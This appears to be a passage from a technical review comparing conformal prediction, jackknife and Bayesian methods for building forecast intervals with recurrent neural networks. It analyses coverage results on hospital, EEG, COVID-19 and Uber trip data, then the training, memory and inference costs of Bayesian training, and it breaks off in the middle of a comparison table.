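The rank argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues treat an entire series as one observation, so values within a patient's record can depend on each other in any way, as long as the patients are exchangeable.

A forecaster with one long series has no other series to compare it with. They can cut it into windows and treat each window as an observation, but the windows are ordered in time. After a week of large errors, tomorrow's error will probably be large too, so it is not equally likely to have every rank among the past errors.

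Even with many series, exchangeability can be hard to achieve in practice. In both COVID-19 tests, the series for all regions cover the same dates, so the calibration errors come from the same 50 days as the forecasts. Nobody could have known those errors until the 50 days had passed. A real forecaster has to calibrate on an earlier period, which may differ from the one being forecast.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun, in *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments*, tested a conformal RNN's intervals on electricity load, treating each day as a separate series. When they split the days at random, the intervals contained 89.9% of outcomes, against a target of 90%. When they calibrated on earlier days and tested on later ones, average coverage fell only to 88.6%, but coverage on the tenth of days where it was lowest fell from 69% to 58%.

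Theory now explains why average coverage can hold up so well. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, studied ordinary conformal prediction on a single series. In their simulation, each error is a sum of recent random shocks, so errors up to t steps apart are related. With n calibration points, the loss of coverage was roughly proportional to t/n. They proved a bound of this kind for a broad class of series whose statistical behaviour stays constant and whose dependence on the past fades. An earlier bound was proportional to the square root of t/n. With dependence over 10 steps and 1,000 calibration points, the new bound is around 1% and the old one around 10%, ignoring constants. The new bound does not cover series with a trend or a sudden change of regime.

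The jackknife does much worse on a single series. In *Leave a Window Out*, Jiang, Barber and colleagues (2026) show that deleting one point at a time can lose an arbitrary amount of coverage even when the dependence is mild. If the program deletes step 50 and retrains, the training data still include step 51, whose outcome shares some of the same random shocks. The model therefore predicts step 50 better than it could predict a real future step, and the recorded errors are too small. Jiang and colleagues remove this advantage by also deleting a window of later steps at least as long as the dependence is likely to last.

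They prove that this restores coverage if small changes to the training data do not change the model much. In their experiments, the intervals were much narrower than those from conformal prediction, which had only half the data for training. But the method retrains the model once for every training point. Their main simulation used 200 points and a nearest-neighbour predictor, which needs almost no training, so it provides little evidence about RNNs.

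For series that drift, several methods adjust the intervals as outcomes arrive. Huang and Qiu (2025), in *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model*, first fit a small model that predicts the size of the error from the trained network's internal features. They then add a correction aₜ to the half-width and update it after each outcome:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(missₜ − α)

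where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, a miss widens the next interval by 0.9γ and a hit narrows it by 0.1γ, so the correction is stable only when about one interval in ten misses. For forecasts several steps ahead, the update has to wait until the outcome is known.

Huang and Qiu prove that the share of intervals containing the true value approaches 1 − α even if the data drift, as long as the errors have an upper limit. If γ is 1% of that limit, the gap between this share and 1 − α is at most about two percentage points after 10,000 steps. The result applies to each forecast step separately and only in the long run. They point out that a program could also achieve 90% coverage by giving an infinite interval 90% of the time and an empty one otherwise. They tested their method on 12 datasets with three recent forecasting networks, none of them recurrent.

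Updating the interval width for each forecast step separately ignores the links between steps. In *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, Li, Menacho and Rodríguez (2025) choose the widths for all steps together, within limits that preserve the long-run guarantee. They report narrower intervals on driving, climate and public health data.

### Coverage on average and coverage for each patient

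In basic conformal forecasting, εₕ does not depend on the new sequence, so every patient gets an interval of the same width. The guarantee holds on average over patients. If 90% of them are stable and 10% are unstable, a valid 90% interval could contain every outcome for the stable patients and none for the unstable ones.

Lin and colleagues found a milder version of this on real data. Across six test sets, a conformal RNN had coverage of about 90% overall but only 58% to 69% on the worst-covered tenth of the series. Part of this gap is due to chance. They scored 20 time steps per series, and if every interval missed independently 10% of the time, the worst-covered tenth would still have coverage of only about 77%. The rest of the gap is there because the intervals were too narrow for some series and too wide for others.

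The remedy uses each series' own history. If the RNN has recently made larger errors on one patient than on most others, the program uses a higher quantile of the calibration errors for that patient and slightly lower quantiles for the rest, so the average stays the same. This raised coverage on the worst tenth to between 69% and 75%, with almost no change in average width. A second version, which reacts directly to past misses, reached 79% to 82%, but some of its intervals were infinitely wide.

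Another approach divides each calibration error by its expected size. *JANET* (English, Wong-Toi and colleagues, 2024) describes an established form in which a second model s(x) predicts the typical error for input x. The interval for a new input is f(x) ± q·s(x), where q is the quantile of the calibration ratios |y − f(x)|/s(x). The average guarantee still holds, and inputs that are hard to predict get wider intervals.

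Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every input. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) note that no method can guarantee this for all distributions and still give useful intervals, and they present a weaker alternative. A dataset rarely contains the same input twice, so without further assumptions it provides almost no information about the errors at any single input. He and Yang assume that similar inputs have similar error distributions, and give more weight to past errors from inputs close to the new one. For a multi-step forecast, they divide the squared error at each step by its recent average, then take the mean over the steps to get one score for each path.

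He and Yang's method works on a single series and adapts to the input, but it has drawbacks for forecasters. First, the result for several steps is an ellipsoid in the space of future paths instead of a separate interval for each day. A path can be far from the forecast on one day and still lie inside the ellipsoid if it is close on the others. Second, the method needs a lot of data when the inputs have many dimensions. Under their smoothest assumption, part of the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/(2 + d)) for inputs of dimension d. With 10,000 observations, this is about 0.05 for one dimension and 0.46 for ten, again ignoring constants. He and Yang therefore compare inputs on only a few chosen variables in their tests on wind power and bicycle hire. Third, their theory requires a series whose statistical behaviour does not change.

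### The Bayesian reply

A defender of Bayesian RNNs can accept all these theorems but object that they guarantee too little. As Stankevičiūtė and colleagues acknowledge, the conformal guarantee holds for any way of scoring errors, even if a random number generator produces the scores. Valid coverage therefore does not show that the network's predictions are informative about a particular patient.

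If a hospital uses a network trained and calibrated on adults to make a forecast for a child, basic conformal forecasting gives an interval of the same width as an adult's. If a Bayesian recurrent network's posterior is good, forecasts from different draws should differ for the child, and the forecaster would see that most of the uncertainty comes from the model and that data on children would reduce it. An interval built only from past errors can't separate this uncertainty from noise. The jackknife partly addresses this problem, since its forecasts fᵢ may also differ for a child, but it does not report that variation separately.

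The two approaches can also be combined. The standard deviation of a Bayesian RNN's predictions can serve as s(x) in the formula f(x) ± q·s(x). Suppose this standard deviation is 10 megawatts for one town and 30 for another, and calibration gives q = 1.7. The intervals are then ±17 and ±51 megawatts. If the posterior were overconfident and every standard deviation were half as large, every calibration ratio would double, q would become 3.4, and the intervals would not change. Calibration corrects the overall scale of the widths, while the posterior determines how they compare between towns. Alaa and van der Schaar complain that credible intervals have no coverage guarantee, which is a reason to calibrate a Bayesian network but not necessarily to abandon it.

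Calibration can't correct errors that differ between inputs. Mean-field variational inference can give intervals that are too wide for familiar inputs and too narrow in gaps in the data, and no single value of q fixes both. Calibration also requires held-out sequences that are exchangeable with the new one. A child's sequence is not exchangeable with those of adults, so the guarantee does not apply, and the width of the child's interval depends on whether the approximate posterior is uncertain about patients unlike those in its training data.

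## Whether credible intervals contain the outcome as often as they say

A forecaster can check coverage by issuing a thousand intervals and counting how many contain the outcome. Alaa and van der Schaar ran this test on dropout intervals in 2020, and Stankevičiūtė and colleagues ran a harder version in 2021. The dropout intervals had poor coverage both times. Dropout may give a poor posterior, or the researchers may have built credible intervals and scored them as predictive ones.

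### When a correct posterior gives correct coverage

Suppose someone draws a network's true weights from the prior, generates training data with that network, and gives the data to a forecaster who knows the prior but not the weights. The forecaster computes the exact posterior and reports a 95% credible interval for the network's noise-free output. Given the data, the posterior is the distribution of the true weights, so the true output has a 95% chance of lying in the interval. This holds for every possible dataset, so over many repetitions 95% of the intervals contain the true output, even if each dataset is tiny.

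That average runs over many truths drawn from the prior, but a real forecaster faces only one. Take a network with a single weight whose output is the weight itself. The prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each measurement has noise with standard deviation 1. With four measurements, the posterior mean is four fifths of their average, so the prior pulls every estimate towards zero. The coverage of the 95% credible interval then depends on the true weight:

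| True weight | Coverage with 4 measurements | Coverage with 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 95% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% |
| 3 | 76% | 94% |

Under the prior, only about one weight in 370 is more than 3 away from zero, so the low coverage for those weights barely affects the average. But if the prior is badly chosen and the true weight is 3, coverage is 76%, though more data fixes this.

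If no setting of the weights reproduces the real process, more data can make a credible interval less likely to contain the true output, because the interval narrows around a wrong value. Suppose the best available setting is off by 0.2 at the input of interest. After 25 measurements, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the 95% credible interval contains the true noise-free output 83% of the time. After 400 measurements, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the interval contains the true output 2% of the time.

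A predictive interval would hardly reveal this, because it also includes the noise, which is much larger than the error of 0.2. After 400 measurements, the interval still contains about 94.5% of outcomes.

A poor approximation, such as one that treats correlated weights as independent, breaks the guarantee too, even if the model and prior are right.

With real data, researchers can't observe the noise-free output, so they score intervals against noisy outcomes. This is a fair test of predictive intervals, but it is fair for credible intervals only when the noise is negligible.

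### The hospital test of 2020

Alaa and van der Schaar set a target coverage of 90% for their white blood cell forecasts. They compared the jackknife with Monte Carlo dropout and with a quantile network, an RNN trained to output the two ends of the interval directly.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile network | 83.6% | 8.29 | 22.39 |
| Dropout | 49.2% | 3.99 | 20.32 |
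| Jackknife | 94.4% | 13.18 | 20.24 |

The dropout network forecast about as accurately as the ordinary network with the jackknife, but its intervals were less than a third as wide. If the errors are roughly normal and each method's widths vary little between patients, all three rows imply forecast errors with a standard deviation of about 3.0 to 3.5. A 90% interval would then need to be about 10 or 11 wide, so the dropout intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 2.5 and the jackknife intervals were somewhat too wide.

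The root mean square errors of about 20 are inconsistent with this unless they are in different units or a few patients had very large errors. Such large errors are plausible for blood counts, and they matter to anyone who wants to correct the dropout intervals.

Alaa and van der Schaar also tested whether doctors could use the ends of the intervals as warnings. They used the lower end to predict a dangerously low count and the upper end to predict a high one, and measured precision, the share of warnings that were correct. For low counts, precision was 66% with dropout and 67% with the jackknife. For high counts, it was 50% and 48%. The narrow intervals were no worse by this measure, but precision doesn't include the cases that a method fails to flag.

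### The missing noise term

According to the appendix to their 2020 work, Alaa and van der Schaar made the dropout intervals by running the network repeatedly with different dropout masks, computing the variance of the outputs, and taking the tails of a normal distribution with that variance. The calculation leaves out noise variance, so by the definitions used here, the result is a credible interval for the noise-free output. But they scored it against actual blood counts.

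The effect of leaving out the noise is easy to calculate. Let s be the standard deviation of the network's outputs across posterior draws and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the posterior is exactly right and everything is normal. The outcome then differs from the centre of the interval by a random amount with variance s² + σ², but a nominal 95% credible interval extends only 1.96s each way. Its coverage of outcomes is

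P(|Z| < 1.96 s / √(s² + σ²))

where Z is a standard normal variable. If s equals σ, the limit is 1.96/√2 = 1.39 and the coverage is 83%. If s is a tenth of σ, the limit is 0.195 and the coverage is 15%. The table adds other cases and other nominal levels.

| Model spread s | Nominal 95% | Nominal 90% | Nominal 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 92% | 86% | 75% |
| σ | 83% | 76% | 64% |
| σ/2 | 62% | 54% | 43% |
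| σ/10 | 15% | 13% | 10% |

Every interval in this table comes from a perfect posterior. Training a network on more data shrinks s but not σ, which moves the network down the table and makes it look worse.

The 80% column reflects a second oddity in the appendix, which gives the limits of the dropout interval as the α and 1 − α quantiles. With α = 0.1, those are the 10% and 90% points, which enclose 80% of the distribution. This may be a mistake in the text, since another passage about the quantile network uses α/2. But if the program followed the printed formula, both the dropout network's and the quantile network's intervals were nominal 80% intervals, and the quantile network's coverage of 83.6% would be about right.

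Even a perfect posterior would give the observed coverage of 49.2% if s were 0.44σ and the interval nominally 90%, or if s were 0.60σ and the interval nominally 80%. Both ratios are plausible for a small RNN on hospital data, so we cannot tell from this result whether the low coverage came from a bad posterior or a missing noise term. Dropout may well have given a bad posterior too, because Alaa and van der Schaar chose the dropout rate, 0.45, to minimise forecast error, which need not give the right spread.

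Simulations by Alaa and van der Schaar suggest that dropout intervals contain the outcome too rarely because they leave out the noise term. The two generated series with a known noise variance and raised it step by step. The jackknife and quantile intervals widened, but the dropout intervals did not, and their coverage fell short when the noise was large. Alaa and van der Schaar count this against dropout, but an interval for the noise-free output need not widen in proportion to the noise, so even a correct credible interval for that output would have failed the test in much the same way.

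### The joint-coverage tests of 2021

Stankevičiūtė and colleagues applied the 90% target to all the steps of a forecast at once. They chose dropout to represent Bayesian methods and compared it with a quantile network and with conformal forecasting. The three datasets were white blood cell counts, electrical brain signals (EEG) from healthy people looking at images, and daily COVID-19 cases in British districts. Average widths are in brackets:

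| Data | Steps | Dropout | Quantile network | Conformal forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 2 | 40.2% (3.59) | 89.3% (16.16) | 94.0% (20.59) |
| EEG | 10 | 3.3% (7.39) | 48.0% (21.39) | 96.5% (61.86) |
| COVID-19 | 50 | 0.0% (61.18) | 15.0% (136.56) | 89.7% (733.95) |

Joint coverage, the chance that every interval in a forecast contains its outcome, falls quickly as the forecast gets longer. If each interval contains its outcome 90% of the time and the misses are independent, all of them do so 81% of the time over two steps, 35% over ten and 0.5% over fifty. Conformal forecasting corrects for this by dividing the allowed miss rate by the number of steps. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues describe this correction only for the conformal method and do not indicate that they applied it to the other two.

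Without the correction, the joint coverage of conformal forecasting fell to 89.0% on the hospital data, 59.4% on EEG and 55.5% on COVID-19. These figures are a fairer standard than 90% for an uncorrected method. The quantile network did as well as uncorrected conformal forecasting on the hospital data and worse on the other two datasets.

Correcting the dropout intervals would still have left them too narrow. For normal intervals, the correction raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.96 for two steps, 2.58 for ten and 3.09 for fifty. The average widths would grow to about 4.3, 11.6 and 115. All three are still narrower than the quantile network's uncorrected intervals, which covered only 48.0% and 15.0% on the ten- and fifty-step forecasts.

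A more serious problem may be that the dropout intervals leave out the noise term. According to its README, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the 2021 code builds on the 2020 implementation, so it probably constructs the dropout interval the same way. The published simulations provide stronger evidence. In the noisiest one, the noise variance at step t was 0.5t, and the network read 15 steps and forecast the next five. Over those five steps, the noise alone has a standard deviation of about 3. Intervals that included it would have an average width of at least 9.9 at the 90% level, or 7.7 at the 80% level. The reported average width for dropout was 4.15, so those intervals cannot have included all the noise.

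The other simulations fit the same explanation. The table shows the average widths for the five levels of noise that grows over time, where level n has a variance of 0.1tn:

| Noise level n | Dropout width | Dropout joint coverage | Conformal width | Conformal joint coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.01 | 2.5% | 19.80 | 92.7% |
| 2 | 3.15 | 0.4% | 25.74 | 92.4% |
| 3 | 3.62 | 0.3% | 32.70 | 90.9% |
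| 4 | 3.91 | 0.0% | 40.74 | 90.6% |
| 5 | 4.15 | 0.1% | 49.00 | 91.1% |

From the lowest noise level to the highest, the conformal intervals widened by about 150% and the dropout intervals by 38%. One would expect model uncertainty to increase modestly, because noisier data provide less information about the weights.

The 2021 tests, like the 2020 one, show that the spread of dropout outputs is no substitute for a predictive interval, though many users treat it as one. The tests don't measure how a Bayesian RNN with a noise term would have done, and neither group ran Bayes by Backprop or posterior sampling.

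### Uber's forecasts with a noise term

*Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* (Zhu and Laptev, 2017), published three years before the first of these tests, describes a dropout system that does include noise. The system forecasts the number of trips completed in a city the next day from the previous 28 days. A two-layer LSTM encoder condenses the 28 days into a vector, and a small non-recurrent network turns the vector and some information about holidays into a forecast.

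The original dropout method also has a noise variance, but Zhu and Laptev point out that it depends on a prior about how smooth the network's function is, and that different priors can give drastically different answers. They estimate it from data instead. The program runs the trained network without dropout on a validation set, which it did not see in training, and takes the mean squared error as the noise variance σ̂². If s² is the variance of the outputs under dropout, the 95% interval is

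forecast ± 1.96 √(s² + σ̂²)

They trained a single network for eight North American cities on three years of data, used the next four months for validation, and tested it on the last eight months or so. The dropout rate was 5%. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals with dropout in the prediction network only, with dropout in the encoder as well, and with the noise term added. The cities run from the highest final coverage to the lowest:

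| City | Prediction network only | Encoder and prediction network | Both, plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 85.9% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| Washington | 78.3% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| San Francisco | 78.3% | 95.1% | 96.2% |
| New York | 76.4% | 85.6% | 95.4% |
| Toronto | 80.2% | 90.9% | 94.7% |
| Atlanta | 78.3% | 91.3% | 94.3% |
| Los Angeles | 76.4% | 92.4% | 94.3% |
| Chicago | 71.9% | 80.2% | 90.5% |
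| Average | 78.2% | 90.6% | 95.2% |

This result is much better than the critics obtained, and it shows that dropout intervals from an LSTM don't always have very poor coverage. The comparison is loose, however, because Zhu and Laptev forecast one day ahead for large cities with regular weekly patterns. Their coverage was 90.6% even without the noise term. By the formula above, a perfect posterior would give that coverage if s were about 1.6σ, so noise played a smaller part here than it probably did in the hospital.

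Extending dropout to the encoder made the larger difference, about 12 percentage points. Zhu and Laptev attribute this to dropout capturing misspecification, by which they mean test series that come from a different population than the training data. That may be right, but dropping units in more layers usually widens the intervals for familiar inputs as well as unfamiliar ones, which also raises coverage. The intervals in the first column also leave out all uncertainty about the recurrent part of the model, because the LSTM's weights have single values.

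The table has no column for noise without dropout. The validation errors include the network's own mistakes as well as the noise in the data. Zhu and Laptev show that the expected value of σ̂² is the true noise variance plus the variance of the trained network's forecasts. An interval of ±1.96σ̂ around an ordinary LSTM's forecast might therefore have reached 95% coverage without Bayesian methods, as long as the test period resembled the validation period. This approach would be close to conformal prediction, but with a normal distribution in place of the ranked errors.

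Adding s² to the noise estimate counts the model uncertainty twice. If s equals σ and the posterior is right, the formula uses a variance of 3σ² instead of the correct 2σ², and the nominal 95% interval covers 98% of outcomes. Zhu and Laptev acknowledge that their noise estimate is too high in finite samples and regard the result as conservative. Average coverage was 95.2%, so the double counting was probably either small or offset by another error, for example from an increase in volatility after the validation period.

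Coverage also differs between cities, which the average doesn't show. The percentages correspond to 263 test days per city. If the days were independent, the standard error of a city's coverage would be about 1.3 percentage points, so Chicago's 90.5% and Boston's 99.2% would both be more than three standard errors from the target. The formula uses one noise variance for the whole validation set. If trips in Chicago are harder to predict than trips in Boston, that variance will be too small for Chicago and too large for Boston.

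Uber used the intervals to raise an alarm when a measurement fell outside them. The test set had 100 metrics, 17 of them anomalous. The system caught all 17 with a precision of 80.95%, which means it raised four false alarms among the 83 normal metrics.

The same method could work poorly on the hospital data. If the root mean square error of 20 on those data is in the same units as the interval widths, a normal noise term with that standard deviation would give 90% intervals about 67 wide, five times as wide as the jackknife's. A few very large errors would dominate σ̂². The hospital data would need a noise distribution with heavier tails, or a noise variance that depends on the patient.

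### Measurements since 2024

Later comparisons mostly repeat the critics' finding. *Conformalised Conditional Normalising Flows for Joint Prediction Regions in time series* (2024) reports coverage for simulated particles, forecast 24 steps ahead, and for British COVID-19 cases, forecast 10 days ahead. Pang and Margellos used the COVID-19 data with the original 50-day horizon. The target in every row is 90%:

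| Data | Steps | Dropout | Conformal forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, noise 0.01 | 24 | 79% | 99% |
| Particles, noise 0.05 | 24 | 43% | 93% |
| COVID-19, 2024 comparison | 10 | 0% | 87% |
| COVID-19, Pang and Margellos | 50 | 15.6% | 92.8% |

Coverage of dropout's intervals on the particle data nearly halved when the noise became five times as large. Coverage would fall like this if the intervals had no noise term, although the network's forecasts may also have got worse. On the COVID-19 data, Pang and Margellos found that raising the target from 85% to 95% increased coverage only from 12.8% to 19.3%.

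The COVID-19 results also show that dropout's coverage depends heavily on the implementation and is not a stable property of the method. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues got 0.0% coverage over 50 days, while Pang and Margellos got 15.6% over the same 50 days with more training series. The 2024 comparison found 0% over 10 days, even though a shorter forecast should be easier to cover.

Huang and Qiu tried dropout at a fixed rate of 0.3 on recent forecasting networks, none of them recurrent, and described the coverage as "far away from 90%". With quantile regression, one network's coverage on solar power data was 88.5% overall but only 72% at its worst forecast step, so average coverage can hide poor coverage at individual steps.

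Only the Uber system and the critics' own tests clearly concern recurrent networks, and of these only the Uber system clearly includes noise. Confusion about what dropout measures also persists. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes repeated dropout runs as draws from the posterior predictive distribution but uses their variance to measure epistemic uncertainty. These descriptions agree only if there is no noise, because the posterior predictive distribution includes noise while epistemic uncertainty excludes it.

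Some researchers now assume undercoverage and correct for it. *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization and Conformalized Monte Carlo* (2026) describes plain dropout intervals as "probably not valid". It still builds intervals from the quantiles of the dropout distribution, but uses held-out data to choose their level. If the nominal 99% interval contains 90% of the held-out outcomes, it becomes the 90% interval.

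Choosing a different quantile level works only if the draws spread widely enough. Quantiles of a sample cannot lie beyond its lowest and highest values, which for 1,000 normal draws are typically about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. If the draws contain no noise and their standard deviation s is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation σ, even their full range covers only about 25% of outcomes, so no level can reach 90% coverage. The forecaster must either add noise to the draws before choosing the level or multiply the interval's width by a calibrated factor, which has no upper limit.

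### A test that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use a process whose noise-free output is known, because researchers can check a credible interval only against the quantity it describes. Sapkota and colleagues already have such a process. Their LSTM replaces a deterministic simulation of a building, so the outcome has no noise and the credible and predictive intervals coincide. They could count how often their dropout bands contain the simulated movement of the 40 or 200 test structures. A missing noise term could not explain a low count. They could then add noise of known size to the training data and check whether the credible interval still covers the clean output and the predictive interval covers the noisy one.

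The second part would use real series and one LSTM architecture, and would give every method the same total amount of data, including any used for calibration. It would compare intervals based on model spread alone, noise alone, both together, and conformal prediction. The Bayesian versions should include dropout, Bayes by Backprop and a stochastic-gradient sampler, each with one draw of the weights per sequence. Every method should get the same correction for the number of steps, and the noise model should allow for heavy tails where the errors have them.

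Overall coverage would be a weak measure on its own. Suppose the correct standard deviation from uncertainty about the weights, s, is half the noise standard deviation, σ, and an approximate posterior halves s. The nominal 95% predictive interval still covers 93% of outcomes, because noise accounts for most of its width. Detecting that two-point gap takes about 500 independent test series, which give a standard error of one point. The COVID-19 tests had 80 series, all covering the same dates.

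The informative cases are those where s should be large, such as a child in a hospital that trained its network on adults, or a mild week when the network was trained on cold and hot ones. The experimenter should choose these groups in advance and report coverage and width for each. If an interval based on noise alone does as well in these groups as one that combines noise and model spread, the posterior adds nothing to the forecast interval. If the combined interval keeps its coverage in these groups while the noise-only interval loses it, at the same average width, the Bayesian method has improved the forecast interval in a way that held-out errors could not.

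## How much computation and memory Bayesian training takes

Published claims about how much computation Bayesian RNNs take seem to contradict each other because they refer to different computations. Fortunato and colleagues, who report "only a small extra computational cost during training", timed the training of an approximate posterior. Alaa and van der Schaar, who call Bayesian methods "computationally prohibitive", base their objection on exact inference, which they consider intractable or infeasible. The HMC experiments support this objection, since sampling one film-review classifier took as much computation as 67,000 ordinary training runs. But Alaa and van der Schaar extend it to Bayesian RNNs in general, even though practical ones, as they note themselves, rely on dropout, and a dropout network trains almost as fast as an ordinary one.

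Besides training time, a Bayesian recurrent network needs enough memory to hold the posterior, and each forecast requires many runs of the network.

### Training time

Bayes by Backprop slowed training of the Penn Treebank LSTM to 0.7 times its original speed, and posterior sharpening slowed it to 0.4 times. Posterior sharpening is slower because every step needs one gradient to move the drawn weights in the direction that lowers the loss and another to train with the moved weights. Fortunato and colleagues call their implementation naive, so better code might narrow the gap. Larger minibatches should also help, since the program draws the weights once per minibatch, however many words it contains.

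Larger networks slow down by similar amounts. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a standard variational method took 1.95 times as long per step as ordinary training on one image classifier and 1.48 times as long on another.

Total training time also depends on the number of steps, which can matter more than the time per step. In one experiment in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, a small non-recurrent network predicted deaths in intensive care. Ordinary training took 52.5 seconds and Bayes by Backprop took 502.4, nearly ten times as long. The ordinary network made 32 passes through the data, to avoid overfitting, while the Bayesian one made 256, and each Bayesian pass took about 20% longer.

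*Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) describes two remedies for the noisy gradients that slow the convergence of Bayes by Backprop. Local reparametrisation samples a layer's outputs separately for each data point instead of sampling its weights. In an RNN, sampling outputs independently at each time step would amount to using new weights at each step, which breaks the rule of one weight draw per sequence. Flipout shares one draw of the weight noise across data points and applies a different pattern of random sign flips to it for each one. An RNN could use Flipout if the signs stayed the same throughout each sequence.

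Tuning multiplies all these training times. If each run takes 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, trying each of Fortunato and colleagues' 27 combinations of prior settings once takes nearly as long as 40 ordinary runs, before any search over learning rates. Ordinary networks also need tuning, but they have no prior widths to choose.

### Memory for 20 million weights

The Penn Treebank LSTM has two layers of 650 units and, with the usual vocabulary of 10,000 words, about 20 million weights:

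| Part of the network | Weights and offsets |
|---|---|
| Table that turns words into vectors | 6.5 million |
| Two LSTM layers | 6.8 million |
| Output layer | 6.5 million |

The ordinary network's 20 million weights take up 80 megabytes at four bytes each. Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which makes 40 million numbers, or 160 megabytes. Posterior sharpening also learns a step size for each weight, which raises the total to 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes.

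Training takes more memory than this. Ordinary gradient descent stores two numbers per weight, the weight itself and its gradient. A simple implementation of Bayes by Backprop stores six: the mean, the standard deviation, a gradient for each, the drawn weight and the random number used to draw it. For this LSTM, gradient descent needs 160 megabytes for these numbers and Bayes by Backprop needs 480. Both methods also need the same amount of additional memory for the intermediate results used in backpropagation.

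Measurements on other networks vary more. In *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, variational training slightly more than tripled memory use, from 0.30 to 0.96 gigabytes on the first image classifier and from 2.09 to 6.85 gigabytes on the second. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* reports a 43% increase in memory use, from 505 to 721 megabytes, on a Transformer that classified film reviews.

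These totals are manageable only because the approximation treats the weights as independent. A normal distribution with a full covariance matrix needs an entry for every pair of weights, or n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries for n weights. For 20 million weights, that is about 2 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take up roughly 800 terabytes, five million times the space needed for the means and standard deviations. Even with the matrix already factored into triangular form, drawing the weights once would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ multiplications.

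The full covariance matrix for a small forecasting network can fit on a single graphics processor. An LSTM with 50,000 weights would need 1.25 billion entries, or 5 gigabytes. Learning that many entries from noisy gradients would still be hard, but memory limits alone are not a reason to treat the weights of such a small network as independent.

### Pruning after training

Fortunato and colleagues also say that their method reduces the number of parameters by 80%, which refers to pruning after training. They ranked the weights by |μ|/σ, the size of the mean relative to the standard deviation, and could set around 80% of them to zero, starting with the lowest ratios, with little effect on validation perplexity.

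Pruning can't reduce training memory, because ranking the weights requires the final mean and standard deviation of each one, so all 40 million numbers must stay in memory until training ends. After pruning, the 4 million remaining weights need 16 megabytes for their means, plus 2.5 megabytes to record their positions. Forecasts do not necessarily get faster, since graphics processors multiply full matrices efficiently and gain little from zeros scattered through them.

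Perplexity is also the wrong test of pruning for a forecaster who wants intervals. Suppose a forecast is the sum of 100 independent weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Eighty have a mean of zero and twenty have a mean of 0.5. Removing the eighty leaves the central forecast at 10 but cuts its standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.22. The new 95% interval covers about 62% of the original distribution. Pruning may narrow the interval less with Fortunato and colleagues' two-width prior, which leaves unneeded weights with little variance. They did not measure how pruning affected the spread of the predictions.

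### The cost of each forecast

A network trained with Bayes by Backprop forecasts as fast as an ordinary LSTM when every weight is fixed at its mean. Computing a credible interval requires a full run of the network for each draw of the weights, so a hundred draws take a hundred times as much computation.

With S independent draws from the posterior, the average forecast has a standard error of s/√S, where s is the standard deviation of the forecast across the posterior. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws. If the forecast is normally distributed across the posterior, the standard error of either end of a 95% interval is about 2.7s/√S when the program takes the ends from the sorted draws, and 1.7s/√S when it fits a normal distribution to the draws. With 100 draws, these errors are 0.27s and 0.17s, on an interval that extends 1.96s either side of the mean.

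A predictive interval needs fewer draws when most of the variance comes from noise. A hundred draws estimate s, the standard deviation of the model uncertainty, to within about 7%. If the noise has a known standard deviation of 2s, the error in the total standard deviation is only about 1.4%. The program should add the noise variance by formula, because drawing random outcomes would bring back the sampling error.

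The number of draws can vary between inputs. In *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, Denoodt and Hess (2026) let an image classifier decide when to stop drawing. After each draw, the program updates a lower and an upper bound on the average probability of each label. At set checkpoints, it stops if the lower bound for the leading label is above the upper bounds for all the others. An ordinary confidence interval would lose its guarantee under repeated checks, so Denoodt and Hess use bounds that hold at every number of draws simultaneously.

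On a set of 1,000 images, with a limit of 200 draws per image, the program needed 48.6 draws per image on average and no more than 24 for half the images.

| Rule | Time per image | Agreement with a 1,000-draw average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 draws | 0.125 s | 98.4% |
| 136 draws | 0.566 s | 99.8% |
| 200 draws | 0.813 s | 99.8% |
| Stop when clear | 0.253 s | 99.8% |

A forecaster could adapt the idea to a decision, such as whether the chance of demand exceeding capacity is above 5%. It would save less computation if the forecaster needed the precise ends of an interval. The guarantee covers only the error from finite sampling, so the answer could still be wrong if the approximate posterior is poor.

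Different draws can run in parallel, but the time steps within one run cannot, because each state depends on the one before. On a processor with enough spare capacity, 100 draws may therefore take little longer than one. Dropout suits this well because the masks act on the inputs and states, so 100 copies of a sequence can share a single set of weight matrices. With Bayes by Backprop, each draw has its own matrices, and 100 draws of the Penn Treebank LSTM would take up 8 gigabytes. A company with many series to forecast can avoid storing all the draws at once by making one draw, running every series with it and saving the outputs before making the next.

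### Comparison with ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained separately from a different random start. The spread of their forecasts serves as the model uncertainty. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that training time and storage grow in proportion to the number of networks, but describes ensembles as the best-performing method in practice for large networks.

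The table applies this to the Penn Treebank LSTM, assuming every method makes the same number of passes through the data. The dropout figure comes from Gal and Ghahramani's training speeds with tied masks.

| Method | Training time | Storage for forecasting | Runs per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 1 | 80 MB | 1 |
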